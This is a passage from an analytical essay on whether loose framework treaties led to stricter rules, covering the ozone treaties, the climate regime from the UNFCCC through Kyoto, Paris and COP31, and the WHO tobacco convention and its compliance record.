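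One year's ozone hole is weak evidence of the long-term trend. The 2025 Antarctic hole was one of the least severe in more than two decades (WMO, 2026), but the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributed the 2026 hole to an unusually strong ring of wind around Antarctica and still expected the ozone layer to recover later this century. Without the fall in ozone-depleting chemicals since 2000, the 2026 hole could have been one to two million square miles larger.

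A gap in the rules may delay the ozone layer's recovery. The protocol does not limit chemicals used up as raw material (feedstock) to make other chemicals. Governments assumed that only 0.5 per cent of feedstock production would escape and that production would decline. In *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) estimate typical losses at 3.6 per cent and report that production is growing. They project that continued losses at this rate could delay recovery outside the polar regions by about seven years (range six to eleven).

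The exemption is clear, and the emissions can continue even if every member fully complies with the protocol.

### Would states have cut CFCs anyway?

IISD credits the ozone treaties with preventing two million cases of skin cancer a year. Estimates like this depend on how much CFC use would have grown without the treaties, and some economists argue that at least the first cuts would have happened anyway.

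The ozone layer is close to what economists call a pure public good, because everybody benefits from protecting it, including those who do nothing. Suppose ten countries each gain 3 units from every percentage point that any of them cuts, and that the first point costs a country about 1 unit, the second about 2, and so on. Acting alone, a country stops at about 3 points, because the next would cost it more than it gains. But each point benefits the group by 30 units, so they would all be better off if each cut about 30 points. A treaty that requires 3 points changes nothing, even if every member complies. A rich country that values each point at 20 units would cut about 20 points without a treaty, so even a large cut does not prove that the treaty caused it.

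*The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (Murdoch and Sandler, 1997) tested whether the CFC cuts of the late 1980s followed this uncooperative pattern, known as Nash behaviour, and concluded that they were consistent with it. A working-paper version, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer* (Sandler and Murdoch), reported that national income and two measures of national preferences explained most of the differences between countries.

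The data may not support that conclusion. *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?* (Wagner, 2009) found that many of the emissions figures were estimates filled in for missing data, and that they overstated the cuts compared with what countries had reported to UNEP. The estimation method may also have created part of the link with income. Murdoch and Sandler's reply, *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol* (2009), argued that governments had based their decisions on the information available at the time, which was this dataset. That could justify using the dataset to represent what each government believed about the others, but it is a weaker defence of the figures as a record of what each country did.

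Even with perfect data, the pattern would be ambiguous. The protocol gave poorer countries ten more years to comply than industrialised ones, so a treaty that worked as intended could also produce larger cuts in richer countries.

Other economists disagree with the conclusion itself. Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared the emissions expected with and without cooperation and concluded that the protocol had a real effect. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, studied decisions to ratify the protocol and rejected free riding as an explanation. Their result concerns who joined, though, and states may ratify a treaty that requires little of them.

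Murdoch and Sandler's argument is most plausible for the first cuts. Canada's delegate pointed out in 1985 that substitutes for CFCs in aerosols were cheaper than CFCs themselves. A country that still used a lot of CFC spray cans could therefore make much of a 50 per cent cut at little or no cost. The argument is much less convincing for the phase-outs of the 1990s, which included poor countries that had received money to comply.

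Cheap substitutes are a weaker explanation for the later steps, because alternatives for refrigeration and foam were still costly in 1985. DuPont, the largest CFC maker, did not commit to a complete phase-out until 1988, after governments had agreed on the first limits and new evidence had linked CFCs more firmly to ozone loss. The limits gave companies a reason to develop substitutes, which then made it easier for governments to tighten the limits.

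The small number of producers also helped. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, and a few governments could regulate most of the industry. Companies that expected to sell the replacements had less reason to resist, especially if their competitors faced the same rules.

American pressure probably mattered too. IISD cites a legal study that credits the United States with pushing Japan and the European Commission towards agreement. But the United States had favoured controls in 1985, when the EEC still refused its plan, so American leadership alone does not explain the change by 1987.

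The discovery of the ozone hole is the most obvious change between the convention and the protocol. It made delay look more dangerous, but its influence is easy to exaggerate. Scientists had not yet established the hole's cause when governments adopted the protocol, and several countries had limited CFC aerosols years before anyone knew about it. These explanations reinforce one another, and a single success cannot show which was essential.

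### What the loose convention added

The Vienna Convention's general duty to take "appropriate measures" can have done little to produce the Montreal Protocol, because it legally bound no state while governments negotiated the protocol's limits. By December 1986 only seven states had ratified the convention, which needed twenty ratifications to enter into force, and it did so a year after governments had adopted the protocol. Since a state had to join the convention in order to join the protocol, the stricter protocol also gave governments a reason to ratify the convention.

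The resolution on CFCs probably did more than the convention itself to bring about stronger rules. It kept the negotiators together after a public failure and gave them a target date, which they met. The workshop and the assessments let them compare proposals using the same evidence. But UNEP could have organised all this without a convention, since it had started the original talks in 1981 without one. Signing a convention may have made governments more willing to continue, but the negotiating records do not show what they would have done if Vienna had produced only a resolution.

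The delay may have led to a better first protocol. If one side had given way in 1985, governments would probably have adopted an aerosol ban or a high ceiling on capacity. Either might have satisfied them for several years, although the American delegate argued that the menu of controls would "buy time" for research and did not rule out further action. Because they waited, governments could respond to the ozone hole with a broader limit. But they could not have known in March 1985 that the evidence would change so quickly, and CFCs continued to accumulate while they waited.

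The limits on CFCs depended mostly on the protocol. Its rules were precise from the start, and its members could tighten them without asking every legislature for approval again. The convention's clearest contribution came later, when its broad definition of harm helped to justify controls on HFCs.

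## Did the climate framework lead to stronger rules?

The climate treaties at first followed the same path as the ozone treaties. After the loose convention of 1992, governments agreed on exact and binding limits in the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. But those limits applied only to industrialised countries, and by 2013 few large emitters outside Europe still accepted them. The Paris Agreement of 2015 covers almost every country, but each one sets its own target and has no clear legal duty to meet it.

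### From an aim to a mandate

In 1991 and 1992, governments disagreed mainly about whether industrialised countries should accept binding targets with dates. The alternative was "pledge and review", in which each country announces its own plans and the others examine them. *The Evolution of Multilateral Regimes* (Bodansky and Diringer, 2010) explains that the climate convention was a careful compromise. Its emissions figure was only an aim, but industrialised countries had to write national programmes and report on them. It also required its members to review, at their first conference, whether these commitments were adequate.

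The review clause probably did more to produce stricter rules than the emissions clause did. In Berlin in 1995, the members decided the commitments were not adequate and agreed to negotiate new ones by 1997. This decision, the Berlin Mandate, gave negotiators a task and a deadline, as the resolution that accompanied the Vienna Convention had done, but did not itself limit emissions.

The mandate also settled what kind of rule governments would write. According to India Environment Portal's *A mandate for the future*, they agreed to set quantified limits for industrialised countries by dates such as 2005, 2010 and 2020, and to introduce no new commitments for developing countries. A 1996 note by the UNFCCC secretariat found precedents for such limits in the sulphur and ozone treaties, which fixed a result and let each state choose how to reach it.

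There was a good argument for excluding developing countries from emissions limits, since they had caused much less of the problem and were far poorer. But in July 1997, five months before the Kyoto conference, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 for the Byrd–Hagel resolution, which opposed any climate treaty that set limits for industrialised countries without also setting them for developing countries in the same period.

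### Kyoto's limits

The Kyoto Protocol required each industrialised member to "ensure" that its emissions from 2008 to 2012 did not exceed a fixed amount, which the protocol calculated as follows:

*Allowed emissions = base-year emissions (usually 1990) × target percentage × 5 years*

Suppose a country emitted 100 million tonnes in 1990 and agreed to a 6 per cent cut. It could emit 100 × 0.94 × 5 = 470 million tonnes over the five years. If it emitted 105 million tonnes a year, its total would be 525 million, and it would have to cover the extra 55 million by buying unused allowances from another country with a target, or credits from projects that reduced emissions elsewhere, including in developing countries.

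The members later agreed to penalize any country that ended the period short of credits. They would deduct 1.3 times the shortfall (71.5 million tonnes in this example) from its allowance for the next period and bar it from selling allowances. But a country could escape the deduction by refusing a target for the next period.

Kyoto's limits were about as precise as those of the Montreal Protocol, though the rules for counting forests towards them were complicated and took until 2001 to settle. The limits differed much more in how large a cut they required. The fifteen countries then in the European Union promised a joint cut of 8 per cent, and Japan and Canada promised 6 per cent each. Russia and Ukraine only had to stay at their 1990 levels. They were already far below those levels because their economies had collapsed, which left them with spare allowances that critics called "hot air".

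To take effect, the Kyoto Protocol needed ratification by 55 countries, including enough industrialised countries to account for 55 per cent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The Clinton administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. The United States had produced about 36 per cent of those emissions, so without it the protocol could not take effect unless Russia ratified. Russia did so in late 2004, and the protocol took effect in February 2005, more than seven years after governments had adopted it.

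### Who met the targets?

*Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the First Commitment Period* (Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen, 2016) used the final accounts to show that all 36 countries that took part for the whole period complied. Nine of them, including Japan, Norway and Spain, emitted more than their allowance and needed credits to cover the difference. Together, the 36 emitted about 2.4 billion tonnes a year less than their limits allowed.

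The 100 per cent compliance rate is weak evidence of effort, because much of the surplus came from the former Soviet bloc and the 2008 financial crisis reduced emissions elsewhere. Western Europe's record is better evidence. The fifteen EU countries cut their emissions by about 12 per cent on average, more than they had promised, although part of that cut was also due to the recession.

Some of the credits were also doubtful. In *Do Carbon Offsets Offset Carbon?*, Calel and colleagues estimated that at least 52 per cent of the credits approved for Indian wind farms under Kyoto went to projects that companies would probably have built anyway. A country that bought such a credit could use it to comply with its limit without reducing world emissions.

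The rate also leaves out Canada, the country most likely to fail. Canada had promised to cut its emissions by 6 per cent, but they were almost a fifth above their 1990 level. Its government estimated that buying enough credits to comply would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. In December 2011 it gave the required year's notice. Its withdrawal took effect about two weeks before the first period ended, so Canada never formally missed its target. Its exit fits the argument of Downs and colleagues that a demanding rule needs enforcement, though Canada might have stayed if the United States, its main trading partner, had accepted similar limits.

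Governments agreed on a second period, from 2013 to 2020, in the Doha Amendment of 2012. Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused new targets, and the remaining countries with targets produced less than 15 per cent of world emissions. Those countries mostly kept to their limits, but the amendment needed 144 ratifications and entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it was meant to govern. By contrast, the London adjustments to the ozone rules bound every party to the Montreal Protocol within nine months.

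### Did Kyoto reduce emissions?

Estimates of how much the Kyoto Protocol reduced emissions range from almost nothing to about 7 per cent. The main difficulty in estimating this is again that governments choose which limits to accept.

Aichele and Felbermayr (2012), in *Kyoto and the Carbon Footprint of Nations*, tried to address this problem using membership of the International Criminal Court. They reasoned that governments that favour one multilateral treaty tend to favour others, but that joining a war crimes court should not itself affect a country's emissions. They compared 40 countries from 1995 to 2007 and estimated that accepting a Kyoto target reduced a country's domestic emissions by about 7 per cent.

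They found no reduction in these countries' *carbon footprints*, which count the emissions from everything a country consumes, including imports. If a country closes a steelworks that emits a million tonnes and imports the same steel from an equally dirty works abroad, its domestic emissions fall by a million tonnes but its footprint does not change. Kyoto may therefore have moved some emissions to countries without targets.

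*Did the Kyoto Protocol Fail?* (Grunewald and Martínez-Zarzoso, 2016) matched countries that had targets with similar countries that did not, and also found a difference of about 7 per cent. *The Kyoto Protocol: Empirical Evidence of a Hidden Success* (Maamoun, 2019) reached roughly the same figure with a different method, which used data from countries without targets to estimate what each country's emissions would have been without the protocol. But *Analyzing the Effectiveness of International Environmental Policies* (Almer and Winkler, 2017) built a similar comparison for individual countries and found very little evidence of an effect.

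There are several reasons why these studies could disagree:

- **The comparison group.** Nearly every rich country had a target, so the countries without one were mostly poorer and growing faster. A small change in the choice of comparison countries can change the result.
- **The starting date.** Kyoto could have begun to affect policy when governments signed it, when they ratified it or when it entered into force, and these dates are up to eight years apart.
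- **Eastern Europe.** Its emissions fell steeply in the 1990s for reasons unrelated to climate policy, and a study that does not fully account for this will credit Kyoto with too much.
- **Averages and single cases.** An effect of a few per cent can show up in the average of many countries but be too small to distinguish from chance in any one of them.

The three studies' matching estimates of 7 per cent are some evidence for a modest effect, but the studies use overlapping data and could share the same bias. They also cannot show whether the convention's loose wording contributed, because they compare countries with and without Kyoto targets, and nearly all the countries in both groups belonged to the convention.

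### Paris: wider and looser

At Copenhagen in 2009, governments failed to agree on a successor to Kyoto. Their leaders instead produced a non-binding accord, under which more than 80 countries pledged action of their own choosing. Bodansky and Diringer noted that this closely resembled the pledge-and-review system that governments had considered in 1991.

The Paris Agreement put that system into a treaty. It combines three kinds of wording, and the verbs matter:

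- Each party "shall" prepare and submit a plan, called a *nationally determined contribution*, and submit a new one every five years. This is a binding duty.
- Each party "shall" pursue domestic measures "with the aim of" achieving its plan. It must therefore try, but it does not break this clause simply by missing its target.
- Developed countries "should" take the lead with targets for their whole economies. This is a recommendation.

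The word "shall" in the final draft of the Paris Agreement nearly stopped the deal. American officials warned that they could not accept it, since a binding target would probably have needed the Senate's approval. The secretariat treated the word as a drafting error and read out a correction to "should" minutes before governments adopted the agreement, which entered into force in less than a year.

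Rough scores for each step show how the climate rules changed:

| | Obligation | Precision | Countries with an emissions duty | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention (1992) | Binding duty to adopt policies; the emissions level is only an aim | Low | About 35 | Low |
| Berlin Mandate (1995) | No new duty on emissions | Medium: calls for numbers and dates but sets none | None yet | None yet |
| Kyoto, first period (1997) | High | High | 37, then 36 after Canada left | Moderate for western Europe, Japan and Canada; almost none for Russia and Ukraine |
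| Paris (2015) | High for submitting a plan; low for achieving it | High for the procedure; varies between plans | Nearly all | Chosen by each country |

Kyoto made the rules stricter for a minority of countries. The Paris Agreement then loosened them for that minority and made them somewhat stricter for everyone else. China and India, for example, had no emissions targets under Kyoto, so even a self-chosen target was a stricter rule.

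### Most plans were late

The duty to submit a plan is a good test of whether binding and precise wording is enough to secure compliance, because anyone can check whether a country has submitted one. New plans, with targets for 2035, were due in February 2025. According to Carbon Brief's *UNEP: New country climate plans 'barely move needle' on expected warming*, about 95 per cent of countries missed the deadline.

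| Date | New plans submitted | Share of world emissions covered |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline, February 2025 | About 5 per cent of countries | – |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 | About 30 per cent |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 | About 78 per cent |
| 18 November 2026 | 167 | – |

The September figures come from the UNFCCC's *2025 NDC Synthesis Report* (2025), and the December figures from UNDP, the UN's development agency. The latest count comes from the UNFCCC's *Draft text* (2026), a draft decision that governments discussed at their 2026 conference but never adopted. By then, about 86 per cent of the agreement's 194 parties had met the duty to submit, though nearly all of them were late.

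Missing the deadline has almost no consequences for a country, since the committee that oversees compliance with the Paris Agreement is not allowed to punish anyone. But the annual conference seems to work as a second deadline. UNDP counted 53 submissions in November 2025 alone, as governments prepared for that year's meeting in Brazil.

The plans have also become somewhat more precise. Of the first 64 new plans submitted, 89 per cent had targets for the whole economy, compared with 81 per cent of the same countries' previous plans. The countries that submitted early may be more diligent than the rest.

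### What the plans add up to

Even if governments carried out all their plans, emissions would fall far too slowly to meet the goals they set in the Paris Agreement. Those goals are to hold warming clearly under 2°C and to try to stop it at 1.5°C. Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), which covers the UN's latest emissions gap report, reports that fully implementing countries' pledges would cut emissions by 11 to 15 per cent from 2025 levels by 2035. Returning to 1.5°C by 2100 after the smallest overshoot still possible would require a 45 per cent cut.

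The UN climate secretariat estimates an even smaller cut of only 6 per cent by 2035, when about 60 per cent is necessary, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *World's climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what's needed*. The estimate is lower partly because the secretariat measures from 2019, when emissions were lower than in 2025, so the same level in 2035 counts as a smaller cut.

| Projected warming this century | If countries meet their pledges | On current policies |
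|---|---|---|
| UNEP, 2025 | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.8°C |
| UNEP, 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.8°C |
| Climate Action Tracker, November 2026 | 2.6°C | 2.7°C |

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025), the source of the 2025 figures, warned that the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement would add about 0.1°C of warming. A year later, the comparable estimate of warming had risen by 0.3°C, and *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (Harlan, 2026) reports that the abandoned American pledge was one reason.

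The third row comes from *Warming Projections Global Update* (2026) by Climate Action Tracker, a research group that rates national climate policies. The update found that the round of 2035 plans had not improved the warming outlook at all and that overall progress had stalled for five years.

Governments' pledges would now lead to only 0.1 or 0.2°C less warming than their current policies. This suggests that governments mostly promise what they already expect to do, so the pledges require little extra action. However, some of today's policies exist because of earlier pledges, and the comparison doesn't count that effect.

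The members could make the plans easier to compare by agreeing on what each must contain. They tried in November 2026 at COP31, the convention's 31st conference, in Antalya, Turkey. According to *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026), the members reached no consensus on the features of national plans and postponed the question.

COP31 also ended without an overall political decision, the first of these conferences to do so since 2009. Chatterjee and Kung blame the EU for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels when many developing countries were ready to accept the text without one. The European Parliament's *COP31 climate change conference* (2026) instead blames oil exporters led by Saudi Arabia, together with Russia, for blocking the reference, and says more than 130 parties refused a text without it.

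In both accounts, a minority can block a decision. The convention's members have never agreed on a rule for voting on such matters, so they decide by consensus and, unlike parties to the ozone treaty, cannot vote when consensus fails.

### Courts that read loose text strictly

Judges have sometimes found firmer duties in climate law than governments thought they had accepted. In the *Urgenda* case, the Dutch Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the Netherlands had to cut its emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by the end of 2020, although no treaty contained that target. The court started from the government's duty to protect life under the European Convention on Human Rights. To decide what that duty required, it used climate agreements and an IPCC estimate that developed countries needed to cut emissions by 25 to 40 per cent.

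Dutch emissions in 2020 were just over 25 per cent below their 1990 level, though the pandemic helped. Developed countries as a group did not reach the IPCC's range, as the draft decision from Antalya acknowledged. A court had therefore made a general duty exact, but only for the Netherlands.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, addressed the duties of all states in a unanimous advisory opinion on 23 July 2025. The UN General Assembly had requested the opinion after a campaign led by Vanuatu, a Pacific island state. The court rejected the argument, made by several large emitters, that each government was free to decide what to put in its Paris plan.

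The court began with the requirement that each plan reflect a country's "highest possible ambition" and go further than the last one. It held that these words limit a government's discretion. A country must use *due diligence*, which means doing what it reasonably can with the means it has. The standard is strict because the threat is serious. The country's plan must also be capable of contributing adequately to the temperature goal.

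The agreement mentions both 2°C and 1.5°C, so the court then had to decide which goal applied. It concluded that 1.5°C had become the main goal because the members had resolved to pursue it in later conference decisions. The members had made the treaty more precise without amending it, whether or not they all intended to.

The court also held that states have similar duties under customary international law, the unwritten rules that bind states because states follow them as law. One such duty is to take care not to cause significant harm to the environment of other states. A state still has this duty after leaving a climate treaty. A state that breaches its duties may have to stop the conduct. It may also have to pay compensation if the state seeking it can show a sufficient link between the breach and the damage.

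Under the opinion, a country does not have to guarantee that it will meet its national target. If it submits a demanding plan, makes a serious effort and still falls short by 5 per cent, it has probably complied. If it has ample means but submits a plan to do almost nothing, it may be in breach even if it carries out the plan perfectly. An easy target, usually the safer choice, can therefore carry more legal risk than a demanding one. Many cases between these two are unclear, because the court did not say how large any country's emissions cut should be.

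The lawyers in Canfil's satellite experiment similarly interpreted general wording by reasoning from a treaty's purpose. But many governments had argued for the looser reading at the ICJ, and they have not changed their plans.

An advisory opinion is the most authoritative statement of what the law requires. It is not binding, even on the body that requested it, but national and regional courts can use it in binding judgments. In October 2025 the European Court of Human Rights referred to the opinion in a case about Norwegian oil exploration. The court found no violation, but said governments must assess the emissions from burning the oil before they approve its extraction. In January 2026 a Dutch district court ruled that the Netherlands had not done enough to protect the people of Bonaire, a Dutch island in the Caribbean, and ordered the government to set stricter binding targets within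 18 months.

These rulings affect countries whose governments usually obey their courts. There is no sign yet of a wider effect on pledges. Most countries submitted their 2035 plans after the opinion, and Climate Action Tracker's projection for those targets did not change.

### The United States in December 2026

The United States has left the Paris Agreement but is still a member of the convention, and will be until February 2027.

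| | Gave notice | Withdrawal takes effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol | – | – | Never joined |
| Paris Agreement | 27 January 2025 | 27 January 2026 | Not a party |
| Convention | 27 February 2026 | 27 February 2027 | Still a party |

The dates come from the United Nations' formal notices of withdrawal, *United States of America* (2025) for the Paris Agreement and *United States of America* (2026) for the convention. No other country has announced it would leave the convention, according to Carbon Brief's *What Trump's US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean*.

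The United States' withdrawal from the convention makes its withdrawal from Paris harder to reverse. After the country first left Paris, in 2020, a new president rejoined within months without asking the Senate. But only members of the convention can join Paris (EconoTimes, *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31*, 2026), so a future president would have to rejoin the convention first. The Senate approved the convention in 1992, but American lawyers disagree about whether that approval would still be valid.

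The United States left both the climate convention and the Paris Agreement despite their loose wording. The convention requires no particular level of emissions, and American officials had insisted on the word "should" in Paris. It is hard to argue from this case that vague duties secure a reluctant state's lasting participation, although they did secure American membership of the convention for more than thirty years.

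### A forum for wider action, or lost decades?

One view is that the framework kept governments negotiating until wider action became possible. When Kyoto's approach failed, they did not have to create new institutions or reporting systems. Almost every country now publishes a climate plan, which would have been hard to imagine in 1992. According to Carbon Brief, world emissions grew by 1.7 per cent a year between 1990 and 2015 but have grown by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016. The draft decision from Antalya credits the Paris Agreement with lowering expected warming from more than 4°C, on some projections, to about 2.6°C.

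That last claim needs caution, because the governments that drafted it were assessing their own work. After 2015, solar and wind power also spread much faster than forecasters expected, and much of that growth might have happened without a treaty. However, Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), a reprint of UNEP's summary, reports evidence that climate policies do reduce emissions. Policies such as German subsidies also helped make solar power cheap. It remains uncertain how many of those policies governments adopted because of the treaties.

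The opposing view is that governments wasted decades under the framework. They rejected pledge and review as insufficient in the 1990s, spent about fifteen years on binding targets, and then returned to pledge and review. Meanwhile, world emissions rose by more than half. *Five Facts You Need To Know From The U.N.'s Major Emissions Gap* (Shah, 2026) quotes Anne Olhoff, who co-wrote UNEP's report, as saying that "we've spent decades postponing cuts to emissions". Over the past decade, 63 countries reduced their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tonnes, but 124 others increased theirs by 7.2 billion.

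But the framework may not have caused the delay. Bodansky and Diringer suggest that the climate regime may have stalled partly because it moved to binding targets too fast, before its members trusted each other. They also point out that the division between developed and developing countries became entrenched, although the convention allowed it to change. On this account, the decision at Berlin to make strict rules for only one group did more harm than the loose start.

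The ozone treaties count against this explanation, since they became strict even faster. But climate change was a much harder problem, because fossil fuels supplied most of the world's energy and were far more difficult to replace than CFCs. A treaty text that worked for CFCs might have failed for carbon dioxide whatever order the steps came in.

The negotiating records from 1991 and 1992 could help decide between the two views by showing whether enough large emitters would have accepted binding targets without the United States. If so, the loose convention probably delayed binding targets. If not, the realistic alternative was no treaty.

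Researchers could also compare the dates of national climate laws with treaty deadlines. If governments pass more ambitious laws just before their plans are due, and keep them afterwards, the treaty process is probably causing some of these laws. A surge of plans before a conference is weaker evidence, because a government can submit a plan without changing any policy.

The American withdrawal is another test of whether the framework matters. If it does, American climate policy should weaken more than a change of president alone would explain, and other countries should start to lower their targets. The first effect will be hard to isolate, because the administration that left the treaties also favours fossil fuels. The behaviour of the other members may be more informative. Their next plans, with targets for 2040, are due in 2030.

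## Did the tobacco framework lead to stronger rules?

Governments adopted the World Health Organization's Framework Convention on Tobacco Control in May 2003, and it entered into force in February 2005. It combines strict duties with very loose ones. It sets a minimum size for health warnings on cigarette packs and gives each member three years to require them, but it leaves tobacco taxes almost entirely to national governments. Many countries have since made their tobacco laws much stricter. The convention's own duties have not changed, and governments have added only one protocol, on smuggling.

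The convention has 183 members, including the European Union. The United States signed it but never ratified it.

### Four duties in one treaty

The articles of the tobacco convention have the same members and institutions but different wording, so they are easier to compare than separate treaties. The quotations in the table come from the text published by WHO.

| Article | Main duty | Deadline for each member | Discretion |
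|---|---|---|---|
| 11, packs | Warnings "should be 50% or more" of the main display areas and "shall be no less than 30%" | Three years | Members act "in accordance with" their national law |
| 13, advertising | "a comprehensive ban of all tobacco advertising, promotion and sponsorship" | Five years | A country whose constitution prevents a ban need only apply restrictions |
| 8, smoke-free places | "effective" measures against exposure to smoke in indoor workplaces, public transport and indoor public places | None | Members choose the measures |
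| 6, taxes | Each member "should take account of" its health aims and adopt measures that "may include" taxes | None | Members keep the "sovereign right" to set their own taxes |

Article 11 is the most precise of the four. It requires the warning to cover at least 30% of the front of a pack, which an official can check with a ruler.

Article 13 sets an exact deadline for a "comprehensive" ban on tobacco advertising but defines the ban less exactly. The convention defines advertising as any commercial communication with the "aim, effect or likely effect" of promoting tobacco, which is general enough to cover social media that hardly existed in 2003. But governments could reasonably disagree about whether a ban is comprehensive if it lets shops display cigarettes behind the counter.

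Article 8 names the places where people must be protected from tobacco smoke but does not define the protection, so a government could argue that a ventilated smoking room is enough. Article 6 requires members to report their tax rates but hardly limits what those rates can be. A government that considered a tax rise and decided against it would have a good case that it had complied.

### Were the dated duties carried out more often?

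If exact wording and deadlines increased compliance, we would expect members to have done the most about pack warnings, then advertising, and less about smoke-free places and taxes. The latest comparable figures are in the convention secretariat's *2023 Global Progress Report on Implementation of the WHO Framework Convention* (WHO FCTC, 2023), because its next report (WHO FCTC, 2025) used a new questionnaire and changed most of the indicators.

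| Subject | Deadline | Members reporting some action | Members reporting every measure on the secretariat's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pack warnings | Three years | 90% require a warning | 56% |
| Advertising | Five years | 80% say they have a comprehensive ban | 9% |
| Smoke-free places | None | 95% have a full or partial smoking ban | 38% |
| Taxes | None | – | 21% reach a benchmark of 75% of the retail price |

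Members do not consistently report more action where the treaty sets a deadline. More of them report some action on smoke-free places, which have no deadline, than on pack warnings. Pack warnings rank first on the stricter measure, but advertising ranks last despite its five-year deadline.

The last column is hard to interpret because the secretariat's lists vary in how much they require and go beyond the text of the treaty. To count as having a full advertising ban, a country must ban ten kinds of promotion, including advertising on the global internet. Only 24 per cent of members have banned that one, so the figure for all ten could not exceed 24 per cent. About two-thirds of members, 122 of 182, have banned at least five of the ten.

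The tax figure also relies on a 75 per cent benchmark that comes from WHO and appears nowhere in the convention, and it counts countries without usable data as falling short. Of the 133 countries that supplied enough data, 38 (29 per cent) reached the benchmark.

A comparison within Article 11 avoids some of these difficulties, because it concerns the same packs and the same companies:

| Pack warnings | Wording in Article 11 | Members that require it |
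|---|---|---|
| At least 30% of the main display areas | "shall" | 80% |
| At least 50% of the main display areas | "should" | 69% |
| Pictures | "may" | 73% |

The binding minimum has the highest rate, partly because a country that requires 50 per cent also meets the 30 per cent minimum. More strikingly, most members have gone well beyond the minimum. The secretariat even describes the recommended size as a "requirement" that about a third of members have yet to meet.

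Not every member met the deadlines. Most countries joined in the 2000s, so their three years ended long ago, but in 2023 a fifth of members still had not reported that they required the minimum size. These figures come from governments' own reports, which the secretariat does not systematically check. Governments may also fail to enforce the laws they pass. Trinidad and Tobago examined the tobacco brands on sale there and found that only 63 per cent followed its packaging rules.

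### Cost and resistance

Two of the convention's looser articles suggest that cost affects compliance more than wording does. Article 12 requires members to raise public awareness using all available tools, and Article 17 requires them to promote other livelihoods for tobacco growers and workers. Both include the words "as appropriate", and neither sets a deadline. Yet 92 per cent of members have run public awareness programmes, while only 31 per cent of tobacco-growing members promote alternatives for growers, according to a shorter secretariat report, WHO FCTC (2023). A school campaign is cheap and few people object to it, whereas helping farmers to change crops takes years of public money.

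Pack warnings also cost governments little, because the companies pay for the printing and officials can check the packs in any shop. Smoke-free rules are harder to enforce because they apply to thousands of bars and offices. Panama makes owners and managers responsible for asking smokers to stop and for removing those who refuse. Health inspectors can fine the business up to $100,000 but do not penalise the smoker. As with the ballast tanks on oil tankers, this gives officials fewer people to watch. Advertising is harder still to control, since much of it comes from websites abroad.

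The tobacco industry resists precise rules as well as vague ones. In 2015 Pakistan decided to increase its pack warnings from 40 to 85 per cent of each side, but the industry challenged the decision in court. The government settled for 50 per cent in 2018 and 60 per cent in 2019, which was still twice the treaty's minimum. In the secretariat's 2025 survey, 66 of the 129 countries that replied named interference by the industry and its allies as a barrier, and 33 called it the main one. More countries reported a shortage of staff (88) or money (87).

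Resistance also comes from inside governments. Mamudu, Cairney and Studlar (2015), in *Global Public Policy*, argue that health officials found a favourable setting for tobacco control at WHO, which treats tobacco as a health problem and keeps the industry out of its talks. At home, those officials may have to win over colleagues who see tobacco as a source of jobs and revenue. Mamudu and colleagues conclude that the countries most dependent on international pressure may be the least able to do what they agreed to.

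The comparison of articles therefore gives only weak evidence that precise wording improves compliance. The duty on pack warnings is the most exact, but it also has a low public cost and is easy to check, and these figures cannot separate the effects of the three. Governments probably also wrote exact rules for packs because they expected to be able to carry them out.

### Guidelines instead of new duties

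The convention's members have mostly added detail through guidelines, which their conference adopts and no country has to ratify. The WHO FCTC's *Guidelines for implementation of Article 11* state that their purpose is to "assist" members and "propose" measures. They are recommendations, so ignoring them does not by itself break the treaty.

Guidelines can still make a loose article more exact. The guidelines for Article 8 recommend making workplaces, public transport and indoor public places completely smoke-free within five years of joining the treaty, although the article sets no deadline. By 2023, 75 per cent of members said they had used these guidelines, but only 38 per cent reported complete bans in all the places on the secretariat's list. Complete bans were most often missing in bars and nightclubs.

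Governments have also used guidelines in court. Britain drew on the guidelines for Articles 11 and 13 when it designed its plain packaging rules, which ban logos and brand colours on packs. Four tobacco companies challenged the rules, and the government cited the guidelines in its defence before the High Court rejected the challenge in 2016. The treaty does not mention plain packaging, but its guidelines helped the government show that the policy had international support.

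Article 13 tells members to "consider" a protocol on cross-border advertising, but they have never adopted one and use guidelines instead. Think Global Health reports that they strengthened these guidelines at their conference in Panama in February 2024. The guidelines on tobacco ingredients are still officially "partial". According to an overview by the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids (2026), they "call on" governments to make companies disclose ingredients and urge governments to restrict additives that make tobacco taste better.

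The conference has no equivalent of the ozone treaty's adjustments, so any new binding duty needs an amendment or a protocol.

### The only protocol

The Protocol to Eliminate Illicit Trade in Tobacco Products is the one clear case in which the tobacco framework produced stricter international duties. Article 15 of the convention requires members only to "consider, as appropriate" a system for tracking tobacco products. The protocol makes such a system compulsory. Each member must ensure that every cigarette packet carries a unique code within five years after the protocol takes effect there, and that other tobacco products carry one within ten. Members must also license manufacturers.

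Governments adopted the protocol in November 2012, but it needed 40 ratifications and did not enter into force until September 2018. By late 2025 it had about 70 members, fewer than half as many as the convention. The secretariat's 2025 report lists only four that had joined since 2023: Poland, Rwanda, Jordan and North Macedonia.

Smuggling was probably an easier subject for a protocol than advertising or smoking in bars. Governments lose tax revenue when people buy smuggled cigarettes, so finance ministries have a reason to support controls. A country also needs help from others to trace a packet abroad, whereas it can ban smoking in its own bars whatever its neighbours do.

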